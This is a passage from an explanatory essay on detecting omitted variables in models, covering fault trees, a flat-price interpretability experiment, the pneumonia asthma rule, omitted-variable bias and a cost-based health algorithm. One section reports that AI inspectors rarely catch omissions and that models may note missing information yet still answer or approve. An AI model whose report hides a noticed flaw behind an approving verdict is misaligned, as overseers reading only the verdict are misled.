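At least three explanations are possible, and they have different implications for model audits. The first is availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A deleted branch comes to mind less easily than a printed one. The second is ambiguity. Without the ignition branch, a reader may count a faulty spark plug as an engine problem, and so has moved the cause to another branch rather than forgotten it. The third is credibility. Readers may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree would have included any important cause, and so take a short list as evidence that little else goes wrong.

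Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations for the underestimation. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, separately observed people generating causes, and looked at how people sorted causes into categories. Availability proved to be a broad threat to such estimates, and ambiguity made them worse wherever the tree's designer couldn't remove it. Credibility caused none of the underestimation, although people had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like.

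The credibility explanation failed, which counts against the charitable reading that the students in the original experiment were sensibly trusting an expert's list. The ambiguity result weakens the finding somewhat, because the students may have assigned some of the missing 39 points to neighbouring branches. This kind of shift is less likely in a mathematical model, where the term for heat loss can't account for a missing pipe delay unless someone has fitted the heat loss to data that include the delay.

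If availability is the main reason people overlook causes, an obvious remedy is to have them list more causes before they estimate anything. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) studied this remedy with managers. It should help most with causes that people know but aren't thinking about, such as a car's ignition, but it can't supply a cause that none of them has heard of.

### A flat with three bathrooms

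*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the closest direct test of whether seeing inside a model helps people catch its mistakes. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, including its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some people saw the model's formula with its coefficients, and others saw only the price it predicted.

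The simpler version of the formula used two of the eight facts, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a constant. The longer version used all eight. Both explained 82 per cent of the variation in prices, but neither took account of the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. This missing interaction matters little in an ordinary flat, but in a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the second and third bathrooms add $700,000 to the prediction, which is far too much.

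The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Four groups saw either the short or the long model, with or without its formula, and the fifth had no model. Participants practised on ten flats, whose true prices they then learned, before estimating the prices of twelve more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. To catch participants out, the researchers ended with a real flat that had one bedroom and two bathrooms and an invented one that had one bedroom and three bathrooms.

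People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing its output, so they had understood it. This didn't help them with the invented flat, where people who had seen a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who had seen only its predictions. People who saw a formula also made larger errors on the real flat, which had a known selling price. People with no model did better on that flat than people with one.

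The evidence that seeing the formula made people more confident in the model is weaker. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula rated their confidence in the model about a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the long model as a black box. The second experiment, which had 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten to match typical American ones, found no significant difference in confidence. It did reproduce the main result, that seeing the formula made people less likely to correct the price of the three-bathroom flat.

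In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they knew there would be a model. This time, seeing the formula did no detectable harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the earlier participants had been too busy with the coefficients to notice the odd layout, and that having just guessed what price the model would predict had pulled their own estimates towards that price.

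To check, they ran a fourth experiment with 800 people, who no longer had to guess the model's output. Half saw a red message beside each strange flat, warning that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the formula did worse again without the message, but estimates improved with it and the disadvantage essentially disappeared.

These results are a reason not to assume that a readable model protects its users, but they don't show that reading a model is useless. The participants were lay people who earned between $1 and $2.50 for pricing flats, and nobody asked them to look for faults in the formula. The researchers did look for faults, and found one by reading the same formula that distracted the participants. They report that they could easily see from the coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, that they designed the strange flats around this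 fault, and that a black box would have made this much harder. People who read a transparent hospital model for a similar purpose also found a dangerous flaw in it.

The red message is a limited remedy because it named the two features whose combination the model ignored. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases automatically, which should work when the recorded features show that a case is unusual. It would not flag a flat for being above a noisy nightclub, because none of the eight features records noise. Asking people for their own judgement first, as in the third experiment, doesn't depend on the list of features. The equivalent for the water heater would be to ask a microbiologist what might go wrong with a tank of warm water before showing them the equation.

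### Broken legs and too many exceptions

The three-bathroom flat illustrates a problem that the American psychologist Paul Meehl described in the 1950s. Suppose a formula predicts, with good reason, that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, and anyone with sense will overrule it. This is the best case for judging particular decisions, because the person overruling the formula only has to recognise an obstacle when it turns up, not list every possible one in advance.

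Meehl was nevertheless a strong supporter of formulas. People who are free to overrule a formula tend to see broken-leg exceptions where there are none, as happened in the price experiments. On the ten ordinary flats, participants who had a model were more accurate than those who didn't, but their adjustments made their estimates less accurate on average than the model's own. On the real flat with two bathrooms, where the model was badly wrong, their adjustments helped but were too small, and people who had never seen the model came closer to the true price.

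Whether overruling the formula improves accuracy depends on how often a real exception occurs. Suppose one decision in 100 involves a broken leg, which the formula omits and so gets wrong. In the other 99, the formula is right 90 per cent of the time and an unaided person 70 per cent. If the person spots the broken leg but also overrules the formula in ten ordinary cases, they gain one correct decision from the broken leg. In the ten ordinary cases they get seven right where the formula would have got nine, so overall they make one fewer correct decision than the formula would have made alone.

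This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally serious. If missing the broken leg causes an outbreak of disease and a needless exception only slightly raises the electricity bill, a reviewer who overrules too often may be well worth having. The same reasoning supports a run-time monitor whose fallback does little harm. It gives much less support to letting reviewers substitute a plan they have improvised, because that plan may be missing something too.

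### AI systems as inspectors

AI systems will probably do much of the reading in any large audit, and Ammann's plans for verified AI include such assistants. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests in about the simplest possible way whether language models notice absences. A model receives an original document and a copy from which the researchers have removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers, and it has to list exactly what is gone. The 4,302 test items are poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect list, combines the share of omissions that the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

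The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0. No model scored above 40 on the code changes. Additions were far easier to find than omissions. GPT-4.1-mini scored nearly 99.5 when Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, but 30.2 when they removed lines. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for an auditor looking for a single omitted variable.

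Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate each piece of text to the others, because a gap contains no text to attend to. They found that putting the words "missing line" in each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9 to 83.3. This evidence is only suggestive, because the marker also shows the model where to look, which would help any reader whatever the mechanism.

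Those models are now old, and a model can avoid the test's difficulty by writing code to compare the edited version with the original. *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, on the benchmark site Wizwand, lists a May 2026 result in which a still older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used a pipeline that writes code and scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, but only 45 on code changes. An auditor can't make that comparison for a world model, because there is no complete original. Fu and colleagues warn that a model could solve their test and still not handle omissions well in general.

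More recent models often fail to notice that something is missing from a picture. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of the subject from each of 452 images and asked nine models about that part. The models correctly said that it was not visible for 39.6 to 70.1 per cent of the edited images. GPT-6.1 Sol was right on 46.9 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 54.2 per cent. On the unedited images, every model was right at least 94 per cent of the time. Three human annotators got 97.6 per cent of the edited images right.

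Here the question named the part that might be missing, so the models did not have to work that out. When they were wrong, they more often answered that the part was clearly visible than that it was hard to see, so they may have been relying on what such objects usually have. People are excellent at confirming that something is missing when they are told where to look, but the fault tree experiments found them poor at allowing for missing items without that help.

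*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how well language models judge whether items fit a rule with how well they list all the items that do. In one task, a model sees 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either judges the words one at a time or lists all those that fit. The largest model in the main series, with 72 billion parameters, scored 77 for judging and 48 for listing, on the same scale as *AbsenceBench*. It could leave a word out of its list even when it could recognise that the word belonged there.

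The gap matters for review because a reviewer has to make the list again to find an omission. Unlike a missing entry, a wrong one is "a written token a reviewer can challenge", as Chen and colleagues put it. When they planted both kinds of error in answer keys, AI reviewers found the wrong entries six to seven times as often as the missing ones. That ratio overstates the difference, because reviewers sometimes object to good keys. With those false alarms subtracted, the detection rates were about 30 per cent for wrong entries and 9 per cent for missing ones, and the 9 per cent was not clearly different from zero.

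If reviewers mostly notice things to strike out, each round of review shortens a document without filling its gaps. A set of 43,227 scored items from a working system fits this pattern. Its answer keys had about ten omissions for every wrong inclusion, although that count came from AI judges.

Most of these tests ran the models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on cut GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from about 26 points to less than one, but this was on tasks where a short rule generates the complete list. Writing tests for computer programs has no such rule. On that task, reasoning did not help GPT-5.1 and reduced a Claude Opus model's gap from 27 points to 10. Auditing a world model is more like writing program tests, since no rule generates every variable that could affect the outcome.

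An inspector also has to act on what it notices. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that models can recognise that a question lacks essential information and still answer it. Further training by trial and error made models more likely to notice the missing information and to decline to answer, but a clear gap between the two remained. If an inspector mentions a missing variable in its report but approves the plan, anyone who reads only the verdict won't learn of the problem.

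Pairing a person with an AI doesn't always help either. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, asked 34 students to inspect the written requirements for two video games, one with ChatGPT's help and one without. The students identified flaws less accurately with ChatGPT, and those who started with it improved less between the two sessions. The experiment is evidence about how novices rely on AI, but it didn't directly test whether they notice omissions, because the flaws were visible ones, such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers. The students also used old versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

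However, Broccia and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation by Mahbub and colleagues in which GPT-4 was better at identifying incomplete requirements than inconsistent or ambiguous ones. A possible reason is that requirements have a familiar form. A requirement that an alarm must sound is obviously incomplete if it doesn't specify when, whereas a heat equation that leaves out bacteria has no obvious gap.

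### Listing first, then checking

The most useful evidence on how to improve AI inspectors comes from medicine. Some doctors use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. A second AI, called a judge, may then check the note against the transcript. Earlier human audits found that between 54 and 86 per cent of the errors in such notes were omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could detect omissions. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one fault. They removed a fact from the copy in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202.

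The researchers tested eight judge designs. When given both notes in a pair, the judges rated the faulty one lower 79 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the design, if the fault was an addition or alteration, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time if it was an omission. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent. In real use a judge sees only one note, and none of the designs was usable under that condition.

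When the judge checked only whether a note's contents were true, it flagged 9.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and 8.9 per cent of the sound ones. When Fox and colleagues told it to check for completeness as well, it flagged 40 per cent of the notes with omissions but also 32 per cent of the sound ones. The instruction made the judge flag far more notes of both kinds and only slightly improved its ability to tell them apart. A human auditor told to "consider what might be missing" could easily respond the same way, by adding a general caveat to every report.

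It helped to have the system first list the facts that the transcript establishes and then check whether each is in the note, instead of asking it generally whether anything was missing. One version, which runs in several steps, caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the sound ones. Another, which puts the whole procedure into a single prompt, caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent. On ten notes where the several-step version and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a doctor on the research team, who didn't know which verdict came from which, agreed with the several-step version every time.

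Even the better version missed almost two-thirds of the faulty notes. Both versions did badly when the missing fact was still mentioned in passing elsewhere. If a note's conclusion refers to an examination finding that the examination section no longer records, the note reads normally and the gap is easy to overlook. World models can have similar gaps. A report on a water heater might discuss *Legionella* in its introduction, leading a reader to believe that the analysis covers it, even though the equation has no term for it.

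The eight designs had to answer without reasoning first. A judge from another model family did better, and with one design it caught about 20 per cent of the faulty notes with a false alarm rate under 4 per cent. It still found additions and alterations much more easily than omissions. Fox works for Composo, an AI evaluation firm, and so has an interest in showing that ordinary judges fall short, but the benchmark, the prompts and all the judgements are public, so others can check the results.

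The method needs a source for the list. Fox and colleagues found that a consultation's transcript is a safer source than an expert's summary. They compared 98 reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the same consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger collection, 56 per cent of the discrepancies were missing facts. An auditor who compares a world model with a textbook account of the same system may likewise miss whatever the textbook leaves out.

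People may not share the machines' particular weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages with planted faults. The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but they found only about a quarter to a third of each, so most of the faults would have reached the patients.

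## Two hospital models, one corrected by reading and one by outcomes

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's models had a dangerous omission, which the researchers found by reading the model. This case is the strongest evidence against the claim that reading rarely reveals omissions. A later hospital algorithm had a similar gap, which professionals used for years without noticing until researchers compared the algorithm's scores with patients' health.

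### A rule about asthma

The pneumonia project's most accurate model was a neural network. On one set of records it had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that assigns a weight to each patient characteristic. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Rich Caruana, who worked on the network, describes a program that was less accurate than the network but produced readable if-then rules from the same data. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. This looked wrong even to people with no medical training, so the team asked the project's doctors about it.

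The doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger for anyone with pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, and hospitals usually admit them at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other people with pneumonia. The rule left out the treatment that linked asthma to survival, so a hospital that followed it might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care they needed to survive.

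The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but nobody could read it. The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home too. The team abandoned the network and continued only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model's asthma weight also had the wrong sign, but anyone could see it and change it.

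The team could also have found the fault by entering the same patient into the network twice, once with asthma and once without, and asking a doctor to judge the two predictions. This would have been a decision audit, done before any patient came to harm. A later version of the data recorded 46 characteristics, so testing each in turn would have been practical, although they form 1,035 pairs that might interact. The readable rule had the advantage of drawing attention to asthma before anyone had thought of testing it.

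### Reading the graphs

Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients, of whom about 11 per cent had died. They used a newer kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one characteristic, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ gives the contribution of a pair, such as age and cancer. A reader can view each curve as a graph and each pair as a coloured map. Because the contributions are added together, an expert can delete or redraw one graph without changing the others. The finished model had 56 terms, and its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than the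 0.843 of logistic regression.

The asthma graph again showed a lower risk of death. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. The 1990s team had not recognised the last two patterns. Caruana explains that the rule-writing program never produced rules about chest pain or heart disease. But the team also had a readable logistic regression. If its weights for these conditions were also negative, its readers overlooked them, perhaps because a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain seems less absurd than a lower risk for patients with asthma.

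The graph for heart rate showed no change in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which seemed odd until the researchers found that the data contained no heart rates in that range. Apparently, these heart rates were considered normal and recorded as zero. About 91 per cent of patients had a zero, either for this reason or because nobody had measured their heart rate.

The risk from age also jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may come from changes in activity or health insurance after retirement. The second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but it could also be a flaw in the model. The model has no variables for retirement, insurance or doctors' attitudes, so readers of the graph could suspect an omission but not confirm it.

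Experts can repair the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing it to show a higher risk. Neither repair adds the missing pathway, because the model still has no variable for treatment. The redrawn graph is also only as good as the doctors' opinion. Caruana warns against removing asthma from the data before training. The model could then learn some of the same pattern from related characteristics, such as wheezing, where a reader would be less likely to recognise it.

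Whether the missing treatment is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that the original pattern would make an insurer's estimates of future costs more accurate, because asthmatic patients usually survive. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen to patients without the usual treatment. An auditor who didn't know the model's purpose could not tell from reading it whether it was wrong.

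The method also becomes harder to use as models grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that contributed most to the patient's risk. Sorting terms by importance makes such a model manageable, but readers could easily miss a distorted term low in the list.

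The pneumonia case has other limits as evidence. The account comes from people who took part, and the doctors' explanation was an informed guess, not checked against treatment records in the published accounts. Since no hospital used the network on patients, nobody knows how many deaths the reading prevented. Still, the readers found a real and dangerous pattern before it could hurt anyone, without a list of what might be missing.

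### How an omission changes a coefficient

A short derivation explains why the asthma rule looked so strange, and when a similar omission would not. Suppose that a patient's true risk of death is

Y = α + βD + γZ + ε

where D is 1 for a patient with asthma and 0 otherwise, and Z is 1 for a patient who receives intensive care and 0 otherwise. The effect of asthma itself is β, the effect of intensive care is γ, and ε stands for everything else, which we assume is unrelated to D. A researcher with no record of intensive care can only fit Y = a + bD. In a least-squares regression, b is the covariance of D and Y divided by the variance of D. Replacing Y with the true equation gives

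b = cov(D, α + βD + γZ + ε) / var(D) = β + γ × cov(D, Z) / var(D) = β + γδ

The α and ε terms drop out because α is constant and ε is unrelated to D. The remaining fraction, δ, is the slope from a regression of Z on D. Here it is the share of asthmatic patients who receive intensive care minus the share of other patients who do.

The error γδ is the omitted-variable bias. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, suggest remembering it as the omitted variable's "impact times its imbalance". The bias is nonzero only if both are nonzero. Omitting a treatment that saves many lives causes no bias if asthmatic and other patients receive it equally often, and omitting a useless treatment causes none even if only asthmatic patients receive it. The same formula holds when the regression includes other variables, once we remove their linear influence from D, Z and Y.

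The numbers in this example are invented. Asthma adds 0.04 to the risk of death and intensive care subtracts 0.10. A patient with neither has a risk of 0.12. One in ten non-asthmatic patients receives intensive care, which brings that group's average risk down to 0.11. If eight in ten asthmatic patients receive it, their average risk is 0.12 + 0.04 − 0.08 = 0.08. The gap in treatment is 70 percentage points, so the model's estimate of asthma's effect on the risk is 0.04 − 0.10 × 0.70 = −0.03.

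Only the gap in treatment changes in the table.

| Gap in intensive care | Average risk, asthmatic patients | Average risk, other patients | Effect of asthma in the model | Asthmatic patients' risk without intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.15 | 0.11 | +0.04 | 0.16 |
| 30 points | 0.12 | 0.11 | +0.01 | 0.16 |
| 40 points | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 70 points | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.16 |

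With a gap of 70 points, asthma lowers the predicted risk, and any doctor would object. With a gap of 30 points, asthma slightly raises the predicted risk, which looks plausible, but the true effect is four times as large. If the hospital sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 0.13, it would send home the asthmatic patients in the 30-point case, whose predicted risk is 0.12 but whose real risk is 0.16, and nothing in the model would look wrong.

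Reading a model therefore exposes an omission only when the omission makes a visible part of the model look absurd, and that depends on what the reader knows. A specialist who knew that asthma should add about four points might question the +0.01. But few people know precisely what effect to expect from a patient's sodium level, so an omission that distorted that graph could go unnoticed even if it reversed the sign. The pneumonia researchers were lucky that the omission was large and that it affected a condition everyone knows is dangerous.

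### Why the fit can look perfect

Statisticians often check a regression by examining its residuals, the differences between what happened and what the model predicted. This check can fail to reveal a missing variable. In the invented case with a 70-point gap, the model predicts 80 deaths among 1,000 asthmatic patients, and 80 die. Its average prediction for the other patients is also correct. Least squares guarantees this agreement on the fitting data because it chooses coefficients that leave the residuals uncorrelated with every variable in the model.

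Testing on new patients doesn't help either if their hospitals treat asthma in the same way. The neural network in the pneumonia project did well on patients outside its training data, partly because of the asthma pattern. More data wouldn't help, because even a million extra patients would only make the −0.03 estimate more precise.

The missing variable leaves a pattern in the model's errors, but finding it requires a record of that variable. Of the 1,000 asthmatic patients, 800 receive intensive care. The model predicts 64 deaths among them, and 48 die. Among the other 200 it predicts 16 deaths, and 32 die. An auditor who divided the patients this way would see the problem immediately, but an auditor with a record of intensive care could have put it in the model. Some omissions also change the shape of the relationship between the recorded variables and the outcome, so residuals are worth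 checking, though a clean residual plot is only weak evidence that nothing is missing. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) states more generally that data alone cannot refute the assumption that this bias is zero.

The model's predictions fail only when the hospital acts on them. If the hospital stops giving asthmatic patients intensive care, 160 in 1,000 die instead of 80. Someone counting deaths could then discover the omission, but only after many patients had died because of it.

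### How strong the missing variable would have to be

Sensitivity analysis lets an analyst examine a missing variable without having measured it. For asthma's true effect to be +0.04 instead of the plausible-looking +0.01, γδ would have to be −0.03 by the formula. An unrecorded treatment that cuts the risk by 0.10 would produce this if asthmatic patients received it 30 percentage points more often, as would one that cuts the risk by 0.05 with a gap of 60 points. A doctor can judge whether either is realistic, which is much easier than judging whether anything is missing.

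Cinelli and Hazlett developed a summary number, the robustness value, that doesn't require the analyst to choose units for an unknown variable. It measures strength by the share of the remaining variation that the omitted variable would explain, after the recorded variables have explained what they can. The robustness value is the share that it would need to explain of both the supposed cause and the outcome in order to reduce the estimated effect to zero. An analyst can calculate it from ordinary regression results. First divide the estimate's t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) by the square root of the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations minus the number of coefficients). Calling the result f,

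RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Their example comes from Darfur, in Sudan, where government aircraft and a militia attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. People injured in the attacks scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace. The injured may also have differed in some other way, such as living in the centre of the village. With a t-value of 4.18 and 783 degrees of freedom, f is about 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9 per cent. An omitted variable that explained less than 13.9 per cent of the variation in both injury and attitudes could not account for the whole effect.

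To judge whether 13.9 per cent is a lot, Cinelli and Hazlett compare the omitted variable with gender. They argue that gender was probably the strongest influence on whom the attackers targeted within a village, because the militia singled out women for sexual violence. An omitted variable as strong as gender would leave 77 per cent of the estimated effect. A variable three times as strong would leave 32 per cent, which would no longer be statistically distinguishable from zero.

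Comparing an omitted variable with a recorded one requires care, because the omission also distorts the coefficients of the recorded variables. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated data in which the supposed cause had no effect and the omitted variable was exactly as strong as a recorded one. The regression estimated an effect of 0.5. A common informal comparison with the recorded variable left 0.31 of this, while their corrected method gave zero, the right answer. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* cites several other criticisms, some from 2025, of an earlier and still popular family of methods that compare recorded with unrecorded influences.

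Even the corrected method measures only how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn a result, and can't show whether one exists. The Darfur figure would be 13.9 per cent whether or not the injured differed from their neighbours in some unmeasured way. Cinelli and Hazlett refuse to name a value that would make a result safe, because that depends on what experts know about the subject. They also warn that researchers can make a result look robust by comparing the missing variable with a weak one. The method therefore can't supply the estimate of completeness uncertainty that a guarantee for an AI system would need. It does make people consider what is missing, which readers of the pruned fault trees mostly failed to do.

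Cinelli and Hazlett found that few researchers used such methods. In 2017, three leading political science journals published 64 papers that clearly set out a strategy for finding causes without a randomised experiment, and only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

### An algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

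The algorithm takes a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, and predicts the patient's total medical costs the following year. It does not use race. The hospital that supplied the data automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

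Costs are a rough measure of medical need because sicker people generally receive more care, but two people with the same illnesses cost different amounts if one has trouble getting treatment. Someone may lack transport, be unable to leave work or children, or distrust doctors, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. The algorithm had no variable for access to care, so it rated some patients as needing little help because their spending was low.

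This is nearly the reverse of the asthma problem. Asthmatic patients had received more care than others, which made them look safe, whereas many Black patients looked healthy because they had received less. In both cases, the records mixed illness with the care given for it, and the model could not separate the two.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. For each patient and year, they compared the algorithm's score with the number of chronic conditions active that year. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8. Compared with White patients with the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, and their laboratory results showed more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

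To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those identified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure is a better measure of the size of the problem than of what a new algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year, which an algorithm would have had to predict.

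The researchers therefore trained three algorithms of their own on the same kind of information, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the algorithm predicts | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
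| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although all three algorithms would have seemed reasonable by the usual measures of accuracy. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A trial version that predicted a mixture of health and cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

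### Could a reader have caught it?

Anyone who read the algorithm's specification would have seen that its target was costs, and could have asked who receives less care than they need. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spend less on Black patients than on others with the same needs. Because this knowledge was already in print, a specialist in unequal access to care could probably have found the omission at the time by reading a one-line description of the algorithm.

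Yet many professionals worked with such algorithms without acting on that knowledge. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. Hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools. Predicting cost was normal in the industry, so it did not look absurd, as the idea that asthma protects patients did. Reading the algorithm's individual terms would have revealed even less. Race was not an input, so it had no coefficient that could have the wrong sign, and it would have seemed sensible that more diagnoses meant higher costs.

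A reader who did suspect unequal access would have known the likely direction of the error but not its size. Costs and illness are closely related, and a manufacturer could reasonably have said so in reply. Only measurements could show that the remaining difference was large enough to change who received help.

*Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Stoyanovich and Wood's collection of readings for a data science course, reprints the study with two other relevant pieces. In one, from 2020, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus recommend drawing an explicit diagram of causes, including those that nobody has measured. For this algorithm, the diagram would have to include access to health care and show how it affects costs. Kusner and Loftus admit that data alone usually can't determine the right diagram, since different diagrams can fit the data equally well, so they want experts and the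 people affected to help draw it. Their advice supports explicit models, but they wrote it after the omission was known.

The other piece came in 2018, before the discovery, when Loftus and colleagues warned that calibration, which requires the same score to correspond to the same outcome in every group, can preserve a bias already present in the recorded outcome. That is what happened here. Someone who had read both this warning and the older research on health spending could, in principle, have predicted the problem.

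### What the auditors had to measure

Checking the algorithm's results did not automatically expose the omission, because the obvious result to check was cost, and by that standard the algorithm was fair. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the two groups' costs were also close among patients with the highest scores. The actuaries who checked the cost predictions were examining real outcomes, but cost was not the outcome that mattered.

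Obermeyer and colleagues could go further because they had an unusual combination of records: the algorithm's scores, patients' own descriptions of their race, and diagnoses and laboratory results, which gave evidence of illness that didn't depend on spending. They needed data on race, which the algorithm deliberately excluded, to compare the groups, and without the medical evidence they would have had only the reassuring cost figures. The 2026 tests of AI judges on clinical notes by Fox and colleagues also depended on an independent record, the transcript of the consultation.

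Comparing scores with health revealed a gap, but to explain it the researchers used the algorithm's inputs and stated objective, which outside auditors of commercial systems rarely see. They found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were. Without the specification, the researchers might have blamed the statistical method or the choice of inputs. Because they knew the objective, they could also see a possible fix, which was to predict something other than cost.

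Reviewing patients one at a time worked much less well. Doctors saw information from the medical records of patients above the 55th percentile, and could have chosen the sicker ones. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so the doctors' choices may not fully explain the result. But an average difference of one chronic condition is hard to notice in individual patients, and it became obvious only when the researchers compared thousands. An audit needs far more cases to detect rarer harms, such as deaths involving driverless cars.

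The scores dated from 2013 to 2015 and the study appeared in October 2019, so the hospital had been using the algorithm for at least four years by then. The study doesn't estimate how many people became sicker or died because they missed the extra help. That would be difficult to estimate because the patients the algorithm failed to select were also the ones who had trouble getting care. In the pneumonia project, reading revealed the danger before any patient depended on the model.

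The audit of outcomes probably missed some illnesses too. A chronic condition appears in the records only after someone has diagnosed it, and a blood test only after someone has ordered it. People who rarely see a doctor are likely to have illnesses nobody has recorded, so the true difference in health may have been larger than the measured one. The researchers also compared only the groups they had chosen in advance. If the algorithm underestimated the needs of people who lived far from a hospital, a comparison by race might not have shown it.

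## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the question of completeness

Unlike the researchers who audited the hospital algorithm, who could compare thousands of patients, engineers who wanted to know how often a nuclear reactor would melt had no cases to count. By the mid-1970s, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without a melt. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that in 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission asked experts to guess, and from their answers put the chance of an accident that might kill 3,400 people at around one in a million per reactor-year. The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

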